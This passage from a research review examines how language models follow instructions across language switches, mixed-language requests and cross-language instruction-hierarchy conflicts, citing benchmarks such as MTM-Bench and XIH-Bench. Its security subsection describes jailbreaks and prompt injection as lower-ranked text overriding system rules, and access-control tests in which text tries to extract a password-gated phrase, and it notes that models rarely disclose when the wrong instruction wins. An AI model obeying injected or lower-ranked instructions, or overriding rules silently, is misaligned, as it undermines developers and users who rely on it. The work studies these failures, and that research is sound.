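| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.2 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3 | 51.9 |
| Command R+ | 89.3 | 0.8 |

Kim and colleagues describe GPT-5 as query-following because it answers in the language of the latest message. They describe Opus and Command R+ as context-anchoring because they stay with the language of the conversation. If someone has been chatting in German and then asks a question in English, GPT-5 would nearly always answer in English and Opus in German.

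The second label fits only half of what Opus does. A model that stayed with the conversation's language would also continue in English after the user switched to German, but Opus did that less than 4% of the time. It usually switches when the user leaves English, but not when the user returns to it. This may be because it treats English as a neutral default and any other language as a sign of what the user prefers.

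That would sometimes be a sensible guess. A German speaker might paste in an English exam question and want it explained in German. Another might switch to English, and want replies in English, because a colleague who speaks no German has started reading along. A model often can't tell from one message which language the user wants.

Bush and colleagues make a good case for following the language of the latest message. Their students in Curaçao and Aruba switched between English and Papiamentu/o when they talked about local food and traditions. The researchers argue that a system that settles on one language after the first turn fixes a choice the user hasn't made yet. The students also switched back to English, which is the kind of switch that Opus failed to follow in the other experiment.

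How often a model returned to English varied by language, and the pattern differed between models. DeepSeek returned to English in 41% of the German and Spanish conversations and in 60% to 64% of the Chinese and Arabic ones. Gemini did so most often after German (78.6%) and least often after Arabic (69.2%). When the conversation moved from English into Chinese, DeepSeek, a Chinese model, replied in Chinese only 73.1% of the time, compared with more than 90% for each of the other three languages.

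Models also don't always drift in the same direction. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studied models that answer questions using retrieved documents. When those models used the wrong language, it was usually English, even if neither the expected answer nor the documents were in English. Opus and Command R+ made the opposite mistake. This may be because their conversations contained earlier assistant replies in German or Arabic, which gave them an example to continue, while retrieved documents only provide material for an answer.

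### A rule about language that had no effect

Kim and colleagues tested the system-prompt rule described above, which was meant to change these habits, on three models. With the rule added, the share of English replies after a switch back to English went from 7.7% to 7.1% for Opus, from 0.8% to 0.7% for Command R+, and from 95.1% to 94.0% for GPT-5.

The instruction clearly failed to bind Opus, which broke the rule more than nine times out of ten even though it was explicit and came from the system prompt. The rule had no visible effect on GPT-5 either. GPT-5 followed the rule by replying in English, but it would have done so anyway.

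Until the last message, the whole conversation was in one language, so a model could follow the rule just by continuing in that language. The switch was the first time the rule required Opus to do anything different, so the result doesn't show that changing language weakened a rule that had been working. Kim and colleagues also tried only a simple instruction. Repeating it next to the user's latest message, for example, might work better.

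Newer models can fail in the same way, though there is no good estimate of how often. Bush and colleagues told GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick to identify the language of each new message and reply entirely in that language. One student wrote "I eat it here and there" but received a question in Dutch. Another wrote in Papiamentu, got a reply in Spanish, and answered in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" The researchers give these as examples and don't report what share of replies were in the wrong language.

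Some language habits seem especially hard to change with a prompt. The agents in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* tended to translate tasks into English before working on them. When the researchers directly told them to stop, they complied less than 1% of the time. That experiment had no language switch within a conversation, but it is another case in which models kept an existing habit despite a clear instruction about language.

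Opus still follows some of its rules when the user returns to English. Its task accuracy in those conversations was 49.9%, slightly higher than in conversations held entirely in the other language. It could keep a list to four words per item, as the user had asked, and still write the list in German.

### What happens later in the conversation

In this experiment, the message that changes language is always the last one, so the results cover only the first reply after the change. Users often continue for many more turns. A model might still follow a rule when answering the first Spanish question but stop by the tenth, or it might break the rule once and then follow it again.

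Longer tests would need to be compared with conversations of the same length that stay in one language. Zhu and Yuan extended 40 of their English scenarios to 50 turns. Between turns 12 and 50, the pass rate fell from 96.0% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, from 54.0% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 100% to 95.0% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. If the user had switched to Spanish at turn 13, a tester without this comparison could have attributed the entire decline to the language change.

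A model's reply language can also drift as a conversation gets longer. *SEATauBench* (2026) tests agents that use tools and talk to simulated users in Southeast Asian languages. In one of its settings, the share of agent turns in the wrong language rose to about 7% late in the conversation, while the simulated user's share stayed near 1.5%. This drift didn't explain most of the variation in the agents' task performance, which fits with Opus giving acceptable answers in an unexpected language.

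Kim and colleagues used fixed histories, which leave out one way such drift could build up. In a real conversation, a reply in the wrong language becomes part of the text the model works from next time, and may make another such reply more likely. The user may also complain, or give up and switch to the model's language. One of the students in Curaçao and Aruba switched to Dutch after the chatbot replied to an English message in Dutch.

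### Promises, other languages and newer models

The earlier assistant turns were pre-written, so no model in the experiment had itself agreed to anything. Kim and colleagues did not include MultiChallenge's self-coherence category. Running those conversations with a language switch would be an easy next step, and letting each model write its own earlier replies would be better still. There appears to be no published test of whether a model keeps its own commitments after the user changes language.

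German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic all have plenty of training text, so the results may not extend to languages that models handle less well. Papiamentu/o is one of these, and students used it more when the conversation turned to their own culture. A model might then have to follow an English rule while replying in a language it can barely write. Testing that would require a good translation and a judge who can read Papiamentu/o.

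The five models tested were versions from August 2024 to November 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. No one seems to have replicated the tests on the models of late 2026. The reply-language figures are probably the most likely to go out of date, since a developer could train its model to switch back to English when users do. It would take repeated runs of all four conditions, with the 69 conversations about instructions scored separately, to find out whether GPT-5's lower accuracy after a return to English was real and whether its successors share it.

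## What happens when languages are mixed within one request?

*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of an employee of an international company who asks a model, in Spanish, to summarise a thread of English emails in Chinese for colleagues in China. The request involves no language switch, but the model still has to follow an instruction in one language while writing in another, as it often must after a switch.

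This invented example shows three ways a model can fail a mixed-language request. An English notice moves a meeting from Room 210 to Room 327. The user asks in Spanish for only the final room, written in Chinese. The right answer is "327室". A model that answers "210室" has misunderstood, and one that answers "Room 327" has used the wrong language. "会议改到327室" (the meeting has moved to Room 327) gives the right room in Chinese but adds more than the user asked for.

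Breaking the rule bears most directly on whether a commitment binds. A misunderstanding matters only if the model misunderstood the rule itself. The answer "210室", for example, is wrong but follows the requested format. Answering in the wrong language breaks a commitment if someone specified the language, as this user did. Otherwise, the model has only guessed wrong about what the user wants.

### Three languages in one task

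Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark, MTM-Bench, that scores these failures separately. Each task has an instruction language, a content language and a response language. Each of the three can be English, Spanish or Chinese, which makes 27 combinations. They wrote 90 short tasks and produced each in all 27 versions, giving 2,430 items per model. In a third of the tasks, the model must work out what a writer really thinks behind irony or faint praise. In another third, it must find the final value in a text full of updates. In the rest, it must describe a change, such as a new meeting room, entirely in the response language.

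Every answer gets a 0 or a 1 for meaning, for language and for following the rule about its form. The rules are simple ones: give only the answer, write a single sentence, avoid a banned word, start with a set phrase, or say yes or no with a brief reason. The overall score multiplies the three:

joint success = meaning × language × rule

An answer therefore counts as a joint success only if it passes on meaning, language and the rule. Across 20 models, the average pass rates were 89.3% for meaning, 90.5% for language and 88.0% for the rule, but only 74.5% for all three together. That last figure would have been 67.8% if no answer had failed in more than one way, so some answers must have failed in at least two.

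A model can interpret requests accurately and still follow rules poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92.5% for meaning, above the average, but 79.5% for rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored lower for meaning (87.2%) than for rules (92.4%).

The response language had the largest effect on joint success, which was 81.9% for answers in English, 71.1% in Spanish and 70.6% in Chinese. Changing the content language moved the score by at most 2.9 points, and changing the instruction language by at most 1.8. Rule-following contributed almost nothing to the gap between response languages, since models followed the rule in 88.7% of English answers, 87.3% of Spanish ones and 87.8% of Chinese ones. The Spanish and Chinese answers lost points because more of them had the wrong meaning or contained words from another language.

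For commitments, it is more useful to compare requests whose languages match with requests whose languages don't. The table gives percentages averaged over all 20 models.

| Languages in the request | Meaning | Language | Rule | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 92.0 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 82.9 |
| Only the instruction differs | 90.9 | 93.9 | 88.8 | 79.5 |
| Only the content differs | 89.0 | 91.3 | 89.1 | 74.6 |
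| Only the response differs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 69.4 |
| All three differ | 87.8 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 70.5 |

English, Spanish and Chinese appear equally often in every role in every row, so weakness in one language can't explain the differences. Rule-following fell by 5 points when models had to answer in a different language from everything they had just read. This is the benchmark's closest measure of the effect of switching languages, and the drop is about the size of the uncertain losses that Kim and colleagues found for some models after real switches. It can't show whether models keep following a rule later in a conversation, because the rule is always in the same request as the question.

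The row where only the instruction's language differs shows that the mismatch alone lowers rule-following by 2.2 points. Mason's experiment with translated system prompts lacked this comparison. A small average drop across many rules could still easily include one rule that fails completely, like the rule about the to-do list tool.

Mixing languages probably affects some kinds of rule more than others. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a benchmark in 14 Indian languages, found that models generally followed rules about structure but had much more trouble with rules about exact wording, such as including a given keyword. MTM-Bench includes both kinds, with a one-sentence limit (structure) and a banned word (wording).

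Joint success was slightly higher when all three languages differed than when only the response language did, by 1.1 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.2). Twelve models did worse when only the response language differed, seven did worse when all three differed, and one scored about the same in both cases. A third language probably doesn't help, but it seems to add little difficulty once the model already has to answer in a new language.

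The scoring is strict about language. A Spanish answer that uses "Professor Rivera" fails because the title should be "profesor" or "profesora". Words from the wrong language made up 4.3% of the text on average, while 9.5% of answers failed on language, so many of the failing answers were only partly in the wrong language, which some bilingual readers wouldn't mind.

Human auditors also changed at least one score in 7.3% of 300 routine answers and 18.2% of 1,022 answers chosen as doubtful. Many of these were borderline cases under the rule to give only the answer. In the doubtful set, the auditors agreed with the automatic rule scores about equally often for English, Spanish and Chinese answers, so scoring errors are less likely to have caused the 5-point drop. A difference of one or two points, however, means little.

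### When only the final value counts

In the update tasks, a short text gives several times, places, deadlines or contacts and then corrects or reschedules them. Only the last valid value is correct. Models found it 93.7% of the time and used the right language 94.8% of the time, but followed the rule in just 79.6% of answers. They did all three in 72.8% of answers.

The models were therefore good at telling a corrected value from an outdated one, even when a request mixed several languages. But they often added an explanation, which counts as a failure when the user asked for only the answer. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest meaning score on the whole benchmark, yet its joint success on these tasks was only 63.1%. An extra sentence may not bother a person reading the answer, but it could break a program that expects only a room number.

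Rule scores were higher on the other two groups of tasks, at 90.6% and 93.6%. The corrections may not have caused the gap, since these tasks depend heavily on strict rules about the form of the answer. Writing in Chinese did not reduce joint success here (74.6% for Chinese answers and 74.3% for English ones), probably because a number or a name takes so little language to write.

A user's correction in a second language would be a harder test than MTM-Bench, where the old and new values are in the same text and language, and neither is addressed to the model. If a user gives a date in English and later corrects it in Spanish, the model has to connect the two messages and keep using the new date.

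### Do models understand mixed sentences?

Bilingual people also mix languages within a sentence. If the mixing makes a model misread a rule, the model can't reliably follow it. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models understand mixed text by swapping nouns in standard tests of reading comprehension, general knowledge and logical inference for nouns from another language. Foreign nouns in English text lowered accuracy, while English nouns in other languages often raised it.

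Putting Arabic, French, German or Chinese nouns in English text lowered the accuracy of all eight models. Putting English nouns in text in those four languages reduced accuracy in only one of the 32 combinations of model and language, by one percentage point. The table gives some of the accuracy scores as percentages.

| Model and language | All English | English with foreign nouns | Other language with English nouns | All in the other language |
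|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 57 | 47 | 48 | 35 |
| Llama 70B, Arabic | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Llama 70B, German | 70 | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 72B, Chinese | 69 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| Llama 8B, German | 59 | 51 | 50 | 50 |

Much of the asymmetry in the mixed-text results comes from the choice of baseline, though Mohamed and colleagues see it as a structural imbalance in how models process such text. Mistral scored almost the same on both kinds of mixed text, 47% and 48%. The 47% looks like a loss because it is compared with Mistral's score in English, its best language here, and the 48% looks like a gain because it is compared with the score in Arabic, its worst.

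The average of the two single-language scores is a fairer baseline, as it is for switch cost. For Mistral that average is 46%, so mixing English and Arabic did not lower its score. Mixing in Arabic did not lower Llama 70B's score either. In the other three rows, the mixed scores are between 1.5 and 4.5 points below the average, which suggests that mixing does reduce scores slightly. The average is a rough baseline because the nouns are only part of each text.

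Mixing in more languages did not always lower scores further. On the general knowledge test, Llama 70B fell from 77% in English to 72% with Arabic and Chinese nouns and 70% with nouns from all four languages, but several smaller models did no worse with four languages than with two. Telling the models that the text was mixed had unpredictable effects. On English text with Chinese nouns, it raised Qwen 72B from 65% to 72% and lowered Llama 70B from 67% to 50%.

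These are old models, but newer ones still have some trouble. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested mixtures of English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, all written in Latin letters, as many people in India type them. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% on the most heavily mixed text. The exact figures need some caution, because three unrelated entries, for Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, are identical in every column, which suggests a mistake in the tables.

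Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) found a drop of about 11% on hard factual questions with mixed text in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* Of the four kinds of mixed text they made, the most heavily mixed had the highest average score, unlike in the Indian study. Both studies compare mixed text only with English. A model might do even worse on a question entirely in Tamil, in which case the mixing itself would not be the problem.

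None of these scores measures whether a model keeps a rule. An instruction like "From now on, máximo four words per item" is also much easier to understand than an exam question, so a drop of a few points on exams doesn't imply an equal drop in compliance.

### Which language does the user expect back?

A model that understands a mixed request still has to choose a language for its reply. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, asked three native speakers of English and three of Korean which language they would expect in replies to prompts that mixed the two. For a mixed sentence, they expected the language that supplied the grammar. An English question that uses the Korean words for "warm-up set" and "exercise" therefore calls for an English answer.

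When the instruction is in one language and the text in another, the right language for the reply depends on the task. Someone who asks in Korean for an explanation of an English passage wants the explanation in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for a better version of an English draft wants the new version in English. By this convention, the employee in the opening example would get a Spanish summary unless the request mentioned Chinese.

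Oh and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least two annotators agreed, so the benchmark leaves out the least clear cases. For over 90% of the prompts, annotators said that a reply in the wrong language would at least make them name the language next time. The five models chose the expected language for only 60.9% to 85.8% of the mixed sentences and 57.9% to 68.0% of the prompts with separate instructions and texts.

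Almost all the errors on mixed sentences occurred when the sentence was in English with some Korean words. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 replied to these sentences in English less than a quarter of the time, while models nearly always replied in Korean to Korean sentences with English words. This resembles the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which some models tended not to return to English between turns.

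GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 16.9% of English sentences with Indonesian words, which use Latin letters, so the Korean alphabet is not the whole explanation. Models were also more likely to reply in the language of the prompt's last word, whatever its role in the sentence, while the first word had no such effect. Asking the models to decide on a language before answering often made the results worse. On average, more than 92% of the replies were in the language the model had picked, so the mistake was usually in choosing the language rather than in writing in it.

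Tests can mistake a reply in the wrong language for a misunderstanding. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant Hindi sentence before English trivia questions. The sentence asked the model to ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, then used Hindi script in 58% of its answers. Under automatic scoring that looked for the English answer, its apparent error rate rose from 41.6% to 71.0%.

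Most of that rise came from counting correct answers in Hindi script as errors. Llama answered 148 questions in Hindi script that it had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of those answers were still right, such as "Colombia" spelled in Hindi letters. Counting them as correct lowers the error rate to 47.0%. Four other small models rarely changed script, though they answered "I don't know" more often.

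### When the reply language is itself a rule

When the prompt in OLA named the reply language, all five models used it almost every time. Models can therefore follow a reply-language instruction very reliably, at least when it is in the current request. Users seldom give one, though. Oh and colleagues looked at 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English, and only 45 specified the reply language. Many of those 45 were requests for translation.

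Models were less reliable when they had to work out the language from a general rule. Oh and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models to reply to a mixed sentence in the language that supplies its grammar. For English sentences with Korean words, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 21.7% to 96.5% and GPT-5.1's from 24.4% to 41.5%. Qwen 2.5's score fell from 75.2% to 26.0%, and adding four worked examples lowered it further to 2.7%.

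Qwen may have tried to follow the rule but misjudged which language supplied the grammar. Researchers could test this by asking the model to identify that language before it replies. If it names English but answers in Korean, it has broken the rule, whereas if it names Korean, it has misjudged the grammar. Kim and colleagues' rule to use the user's latest language also left the choice to the model, though recognising the language of a whole message should be much easier. Developers who know which language they want would do better to name it.

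Das and colleagues told the models to reply in the same language and script as the input. By their count, Claude Opus 4.6 reverted to English in 35.9% of its replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 44.5% and Llama-3.1-70B in 97.5%. The measure looks unreliable, though, so these rates aren't strong evidence that models often break an explicit rule about language. Two models that the researchers had trained on mixed text scored 99.9%, which the researchers attribute to the Latin letters in the output and not to a real failure. If the measure can count Hindi in Latin letters as English, the rates for Opus and the others may also be too high. The rule is also hard to apply when the input is partly English, since it doesn't specify how much English the reply may contain.

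## Which instruction wins when two conflict in different languages?

Suppose a developer's system prompt tells a model, in English, to put its entire answer in JSON, a format that other software can read. A user then asks in Hindi for XML, another such format. The model can't follow both instructions, and if the developer's software reads only JSON, an XML answer will break the product.

The instruction hierarchy is meant to settle such conflicts by ranking the system prompt over the user, and the user over text that tools return, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI trains its models on a slightly longer version, which puts OpenAI's system messages above the developer's. Tool text ranks last because it is usually material to work on rather than instructions to follow, though the two can be hard to tell apart. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that an email that is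 plain information in one conversation can, in another, amount to a request for project details that the system prompt forbids the model to share.

Priority under this ranking depends on an instruction's source, not its language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, gives each instruction the authority of the message that contains it. The developer's JSON rule should therefore take priority, even if the developer had written it in Hindi and the user had replied in English.

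Conflicts about which language to use are a different matter. In an example from *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt demanded a reply only in French and the user demanded one only in English, with both demands written in English. The model replied in French. When the researchers swapped the two demands, it still began with a long passage in French before drifting into English. The model seems to have started in French whether the system prompt or the user asked for it, but two examples are weak evidence.

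### How XIH-Bench tests the ranking

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether 13 models follow the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions when the language of each varies. Their benchmark, XIH-Bench, has 78,894 items. Each instruction can be in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese, which makes 36 combinations. The ranking in each item is system over user, system over tool, or user over tool.

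There are four kinds of conflict. In format conflicts, the two instructions require incompatible outputs, such as JSON and XML, or at least 50 sentences and no more than 20. In task conflicts, the higher-ranked instruction is to translate a passage into Korean, and the lower-ranked one is a question about the passage. In access-control conflicts, the model may say "Access Granted" only to someone who gives the right code, and the lower-ranked text is an attempt to get those words without the code. In persona conflicts, the two instructions assign different personas, and the model has to introduce itself.

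Models fail some of these tasks even when nothing conflicts. To separate that weakness from the effect of the conflict, Moon and colleagues divide one score by the other:

compliance rate = score with the conflicting instruction / score without it

If a model follows the higher-ranked instruction in 90% of items when that instruction appears alone, and in 54% when a lower-ranked instruction contradicts it, its rate is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. A weaker model that fell from 60% to 54% would have a rate of 0.90, because the conflict reduced its compliance less.

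The rate measures how often a model follows the higher-ranked instruction, so a low rate doesn't always mean that the model followed the lower-ranked one. If one instruction asks for at least 50 sentences and the other for at most 20, the model might write 35 and satisfy neither. A botched translation also counts the same as an answer to the rival question.

The benchmark provides evidence about cases where the rules and the messages are in different languages, which is the Hindi-speaking user's situation from the first message on. It doesn't test a language switch partway through a conversation, because most items are a single turn.

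### English on top, English underneath

Models often failed to follow the higher-ranked instruction. Their average compliance with it was 45.2% when system and user instructions conflicted, 56.1% for system and tool, and 60.9% for user and tool. Small open-weight models pulled those averages down, but size alone didn't help much. The three Llama models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, scored about the same, and Qwen3-30B did worse than Qwen3-4B.

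The next table shows six of the models. In every column, a higher percentage means that the higher-ranked instruction survived better.

| Model | Higher-ranked instruction in English | Higher-ranked in another language | Lower-ranked instruction in English | Lower-ranked in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.9 | 87.4 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 | 58.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
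| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.5 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Mistral-Small | 36.5 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 21.5 |

GPT-5 averaged above 95% in every language, whether the language was used in the system prompt or the user message. Its lowest score for any combination was 88.8%, with a Chinese system prompt and a Spanish user message. In the other models, a language could help in one position and hurt in the other. GPT-5-mini followed a higher-ranked rule more reliably when the rule was in English, but it was also more likely to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it was in English.

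Moon and colleagues explain that a model that follows English instructions more readily does so whether they appear in the system prompt or the user message. Mason's experiment couldn't show the effect in user messages because it translated only the system prompt. Hindi mostly shows the reverse pattern and is among the easiest languages to override. Averaged over all 13 models, the compliance rate was 52.4% for an English system prompt facing a Hindi user message, and 41.0% when the languages were swapped. On average, models would follow a developer's JSON rule about 11 points less often if it were written in Hindi for users who write in English than if it were written in English for users who write in Hindi.

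Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap between languages. It followed the higher-ranked instruction 71.0% of the time when that instruction was in English and at most 59.7% of the time when it was in any other language. English's advantage came entirely from system prompts. When a system prompt conflicted with tool text, Claude followed it about 81% of the time in English and 58% to 63% of the time in other languages. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's instruction, the figures were about 40% and 24% to 28%. When the higher-ranked instruction came from the user, Claude followed it 92% or 93% of the time in English, German and Spanish alike. Claude may have seen far more English system prompts in training, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

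Some of Claude's low scores when system prompts conflict with users may reflect intended behaviour. Askell and colleagues rank the companies that build on Claude above its users, but call this "not a strict hierarchy". They let users adjust Claude's behaviour within the limits the company sets. For instance, a company can stop users from changing the reply language, which implies that users can otherwise change it. If a system prompt asks for JSON without ruling out other formats, a user's request for XML might be within the limits, but XIH-Bench would still mark Claude wrong for granting it.

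That defence can't explain the advantage of English, because this kind of flexibility should be equal in all languages. It also doesn't cover tool text, since the constitution treats instructions inside tool results as information, not commands.

### Do models favour the languages they know best?

Qwen3-30B followed higher-ranked instructions 25.2% of the time when they were in Chinese, compared with 20% or 21% for the other languages. Mistral-Small's rate was highest for German (40.6%) and lowest for Hindi and Chinese (both 30.5%). Moon and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, since Qwen is known for its Chinese and Mistral for its European languages. They argue that a model's favoured language gains an "implicit authority", so instructions in that language are more likely to be followed when they rank higher and harder to override when they rank lower.

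The figures support the first half of that claim better than the second. When the lower-ranked instruction was in Chinese, Qwen's compliance rate was 19.9%, against an average of 21.2% for the other five languages. But Hindi, at 27.5%, accounts for the whole difference. The other four average 19.6%, so Chinese was no harder to override than English or the European languages. Similarly, Mistral-Small's European languages look hard to override only when the comparison includes Hindi.

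Two smaller Mistral models, Ministral-14B and Ministral-8B, fit the theory even less well. In both, Chinese was the strongest language from above and the hardest to override from below. If specialisation were the cause, that language should have been French or another European one. Models differ in which languages they obey most readily, but a developer can't predict the order from a model's reputation and would have to measure it.

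### Two languages are easier than one

Moon and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 models had a higher compliance rate when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages, although working across languages might be expected to make a conflict harder to resolve. The average gain was 3.0 percentage points. They call this the Language Boundary Effect. All 15 possible language pairs showed a gain, from 2.2 to 4.0 points, so the effect doesn't come from a single unusual pair.

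The size of the gain depended heavily on the sources:

| Pairing | Same language (%) | Different languages (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System over tool | 55.0 | 56.3 | 1.3 |
| System over user | 43.9 | 45.4 | 1.6 |
| User over tool | 55.7 | 62.0 | 6.2 |

So the effect mainly concerns users and tool text, and it would do little for the developer with the JSON rule. It also varied by type of conflict. In an analysis that adjusted for the model, the pairing and the languages in each position, a language difference reduced the damage by 4.1 points for format conflicts and 3.1 for task conflicts, and made no difference for persona conflicts.

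GPT-5, which handled the hierarchy best, was the only model that a change of language did not help. Its compliance rate was about 0.9 points lower across two languages than within one. In the most common pairing, system over user, it was 2.8 points lower (93.4% against 96.2%). This gap is probably real, since it is based on 12,000 answers to cross-language conflicts and 2,400 to same-language ones, although all of them reuse the same 400 tasks. All 13 models now have successors, and if those resemble GPT-5 more than the others, a change of language may already help less.

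### Why would a second language help?

Moon and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily tell which source each instruction came from when one is in English and the other in Hindi than when both are in English. In support, they cite earlier work in which marking every piece of text with its source made models better at following the hierarchy. They present this as a hypothesis because they measured only the models' answers, not their internal workings.

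There is at least one other explanation. Some scores depend strongly on the language assigned to the lower-ranked instruction even in the items without a conflict, where that instruction is absent. For example, in the system-over-tool items, GPT-5-nano scored 72% to 75% when that language was Hindi and at least 93% when it was any other, most likely because the text the model had to work on was in that language too.

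If so, a cross-language item might have an English instruction to translate, followed by a Hindi passage and a Hindi question. The model could treat all the Hindi text, including the question, as material to translate. It would then get the right result without better understanding who said what. Putting the passage in a third language would distinguish between the two explanations.

Position could also matter. In an ordinary conversation the system prompt comes first, so a model that always followed the latest message would break the hierarchy regardless of which message had more authority. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested for this in *Position, Role or Label?* by keeping the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varying only each instruction's position, chat role (system, user or tool) and source label. They ran 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without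 step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 26 set-ups.

The outcome depended heavily on order and message boundaries. The first of two conflicting lines won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% when each had its own message. The system role gave little protection. In tasks about choosing a tool or writing a file, a policy placed first in the real system message won less often in all 26 set-ups than the same text placed first in a user message with a label.

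The Qwen 3 models in that study followed the later of two conflicting lines 69% to 89% of the time. Qwen's very low scores on XIH-Bench may therefore be due more to the order of the instructions than to any judgement about their sources. Order alone can't explain the Language Boundary Effect, since it should be the same in both conditions, but a change of language might weaken a model's preference for the latest message.

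None of the seven experiments by Laddha and colleagues varied language. Doing so would be a good test of the source-separation idea. If a change of language helps because it marks the source of an instruction, it should help less when each instruction already has a clear label. If it helps just as much with the labels, it must be helping for another reason.

### Consequences for security

Many attacks on language models are attempts to make lower-ranked instructions override higher-ranked ones. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes jailbreaks as users trying to override a system prompt's safety rules, and prompt injection as tool text trying to override the user. Attackers also choose which language to write in, so a safeguard tested only in English may be weaker than it looks.

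Language was still a secondary factor in the access-control items. Compliance rates were about 50% across the six models in the first table. Changing the language of the developer's rule moved these rates by up to 8.6 points, and changing the language of the attack moved them by up to 5.5. The models were highly vulnerable in every language. The advantage of cross-language conflicts offers no real defence, because it is small and an attacker can use the same language as the rule.

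Users may not notice when the wrong instruction wins. In Laddha and colleagues' tests of two-way conflicts, a keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

### When users change their own rule

In all of these conflicts, the model should resist the lower-ranked instruction, but it should accept a user's change to their own earlier instruction. For example, someone who set a four-word limit in English might later write in Spanish that up to ten words is fine from now on. Both messages come from the same person, so under OpenAI's rules the newer one replaces the older.

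So the same Spanish sentence can be a legitimate revision or an improper override, depending on who set the original limit and who is trying to change it.

| Who set the four-word limit, in English | What comes next, in Spanish | Limit for the next list |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user allows ten words | Ten words |
| The developer | The user allows ten words | Four words, unless the developer lets users change it |
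| The user | A web page tells the model to use ten words | Four words |
| The user | The user asks for a list and doesn't mention length | Four words |

The last row is the simple switch of language that Kim and colleagues studied. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that can't tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. On this advice, a new language shouldn't be enough to cancel the limit, even though it might look like a new subject.

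The source-separation idea becomes worrying in the first row. A model that treated a change of language as a sign of a different, less trusted source would do well on XIH-Bench, but for the same reason it might wrongly keep applying the four-word limit after the user had raised it. A language difference could also help the model keep the old and new rules distinct and identify which came later. XIH-Bench can't show which of these happens, because its two instructions never come from the same source.

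No known study directly tests conflicting instructions given in different languages, though one may exist. *StateWise* covers rules that users amend or withdraw, and *DynaRev* (2026) covers web agents whose goals change partway through a task, but neither is known to test changes given in a new language.

Studies that don't vary language give a rough baseline. Laddha and colleagues put a user's instruction and a conflicting note, labelled as saved from an earlier session, in two separate messages that both had the user role. The later message clearly won in only 16 of the 26 set-ups. But neither message claimed to replace the other, and people revising a rule usually make clear that they are doing so. The models Zhu and Yuan tested almost always accepted such revisions in English when there was no outdated list of rules to mislead them. A serious failure to accept revisions in a second language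 would therefore be easy to detect by translating only the revising message.

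## What inside the model could carry a rule from one language to another?

The tests so far compare what models write, so they can show that an English rule still shapes a Spanish list, but not how. A model might convert the rule and the request into a form that doesn't depend on language, or into something close to English. Or it might handle Spanish requests largely separately, so that an English rule barely affects them. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models, where they can read and change the numbers the model computes.

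### Layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something to add to every list. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Llama 2 7B, an old model that researchers still study, has 32 layers. Gemma 3 4B has 34, with 2,560 numbers in each hidden state.

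new hidden state = old hidden state + what the layer computes from this token and the ones before it

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer also uses the earlier tokens, so a model can follow a rule without memorising it. While the model writes a Spanish list, every layer can use the hidden states of the English words "four words at most". A rule can therefore carry over if those English states are in a form the model can use when it writes Spanish.

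Many researchers think models have internal representations that are at least partly shared across languages, meaning that they stand for the same thing whichever language expressed it. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises a three-stage account from several earlier studies, in which early layers convert the input language into these shared representations, middle layers work on them, and late layers convert the result into the output language. On this account, a switch from English to Spanish changes the work of the early and late layers, but the middle layers can combine the four-word limit with the new question much as before.

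### Copying a hidden state from one run to another

Activation patching tests such claims by changing a hidden state and observing what happens to the output. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used it on Llama 2 7B as follows:

1. They gave the model a prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian, and saved the last token's hidden state after one layer.
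2. They gave it another prompt, to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese.
3. During this second run, they replaced the last token's hidden state after the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue.
4. They checked which word the model now favoured, and repeated the procedure for every layer.

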